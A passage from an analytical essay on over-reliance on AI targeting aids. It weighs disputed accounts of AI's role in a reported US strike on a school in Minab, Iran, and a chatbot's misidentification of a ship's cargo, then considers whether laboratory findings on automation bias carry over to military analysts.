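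Someone caught the error, and the most useful missing fact is how. If an officer routinely asked for the underlying manifest, the ordinary procedure worked, though late, but if someone noticed an oddity by chance, the next false report may get through. The error rate is also unknown. Analysts may have produced thousands of sound reports with the same tools, or several false ones that nobody has found.

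### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyiba elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Iranian state media put the dead at 168 children and 14 adults (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The school had once been part of a naval base. Satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Early findings pointed to outdated information about the target.

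There is less agreement about AI's role in the strike on the Iranian school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot had apparently played no decisive part in selecting the target, and described failures throughout the process, from maintaining the data to the strike. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) summarizes a September Bloomberg report in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review counted overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old imagery and staff cuts. Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, and the review itself would be better evidence if it were released.

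The accounts also imply different human failures. Cohen's sources said that senior commanders, for the sake of "expediency", bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. A commander who sees such a warning and goes ahead has accepted a risk, perhaps recklessly, but has not been fooled by a machine. Training officers to doubt software would therefore do little to prevent such decisions.

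Lower-level reviewers may have faced a hidden error. Semafor reported that people working from old information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target. In the earlier rule for when a check is worth its time, d is the chance of exposing the error, and it would have been close to zero however often they checked the recommendation against the record. Comparing old and new satellite images would have exposed the error. An analyst's note about the school might have too, but the military missed it, according to The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times.

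By Keating's account, US forces struck about 1,000 targets that day with Maven's help. Comparing images for ten minutes per target would have taken about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. Analysts could do that work much more easily in the weeks before an attack than on the morning of one.

| | Chinese ship | Minab school |
|---|---|---|
| Reported consistently | A chatbot misidentified the cargo; US forces called off the operation | A US strike hit a school; the information about the target was out of date |
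| In dispute or resting on weak sources | Whether AI also wrote up the finding as a standard report | How far reliance on AI contributed |
| Unknown | The real cargo; what the analyst checked; how the error came to light | Whether Maven recommended this target; what each person who approved it could see; the full findings of the inquiry |

According to Keating, Palantir responded to the strike with changes meant to make the system re-examine its underlying intelligence before recommending a target. This could help a great deal if the system compares its records with current images. If it only rereads the same records, it will confirm the same mistakes, and officers who know that the software "re-reviews" its evidence may feel less need to check it themselves.

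### Do the findings carry over?

The best argument that laboratory findings apply to subtle errors is that an officer decides whether to check advice before knowing what kind of error, if any, it contains. A good record, a heavy workload and a recommendation that takes no effort to accept should all reduce checking in the same way whether the software has misread one radar return or relied on a ten-year-old file. People may even detect errors better in the laboratory than in the field. Students in the cockpit experiment followed most of the wrong directives despite contradicting evidence on the same screen, and there is no obvious reason why officers would do better when that evidence is in another agency's database. The chatbot puzzles also support this view, since people accepted wrong answers that they could have checked in their heads.

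Professional analysts might do better than the students, however, because their work includes tracing claims to sources. Whoever stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship may have checked the sources in this way.

The argument is much weaker for the remedies. Failure training, transparency and orders to verify all depend on the error being visible to an officer who looks more carefully. If a recommendation is based on stale data, checking it against more stale data won't reveal the error. A display that explains its reasons may even make the error look well supported. Training against one kind of failure also may not transfer to another, as the Berlin experiments found.

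Most experiments made the aid wrong in between 6% and 50% of cases, so the over-reliance rates they measured are probably lower than the rate to expect from an officer who has seen only good advice for a year.

Systematic errors also occur together. If fifty unrelated mistakes are spread over a year, a headquarters has a chance to find one and fix its cause before the next. If one outdated file produces fifty bad targets for the opening day of a campaign, all fifty strikes may be over before anyone learns of the first error. The average over-reliance rate would be the same in both cases.

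Researchers could test much of this by giving military analysts the same wrong recommendation and randomly varying whether the contradicting evidence is on the screen, in another system that takes two minutes to open, or absent. They could also vary how often the advice is wrong. A group that saw one error per 200 recommendations would need to make 12,000 decisions to encounter 60 errors. At 30 seconds per decision, that is 100 hours of work, which 25 analysts could finish in half a day. For analysts with no contradicting evidence, it would make sense to measure whether they ask how old the data is.
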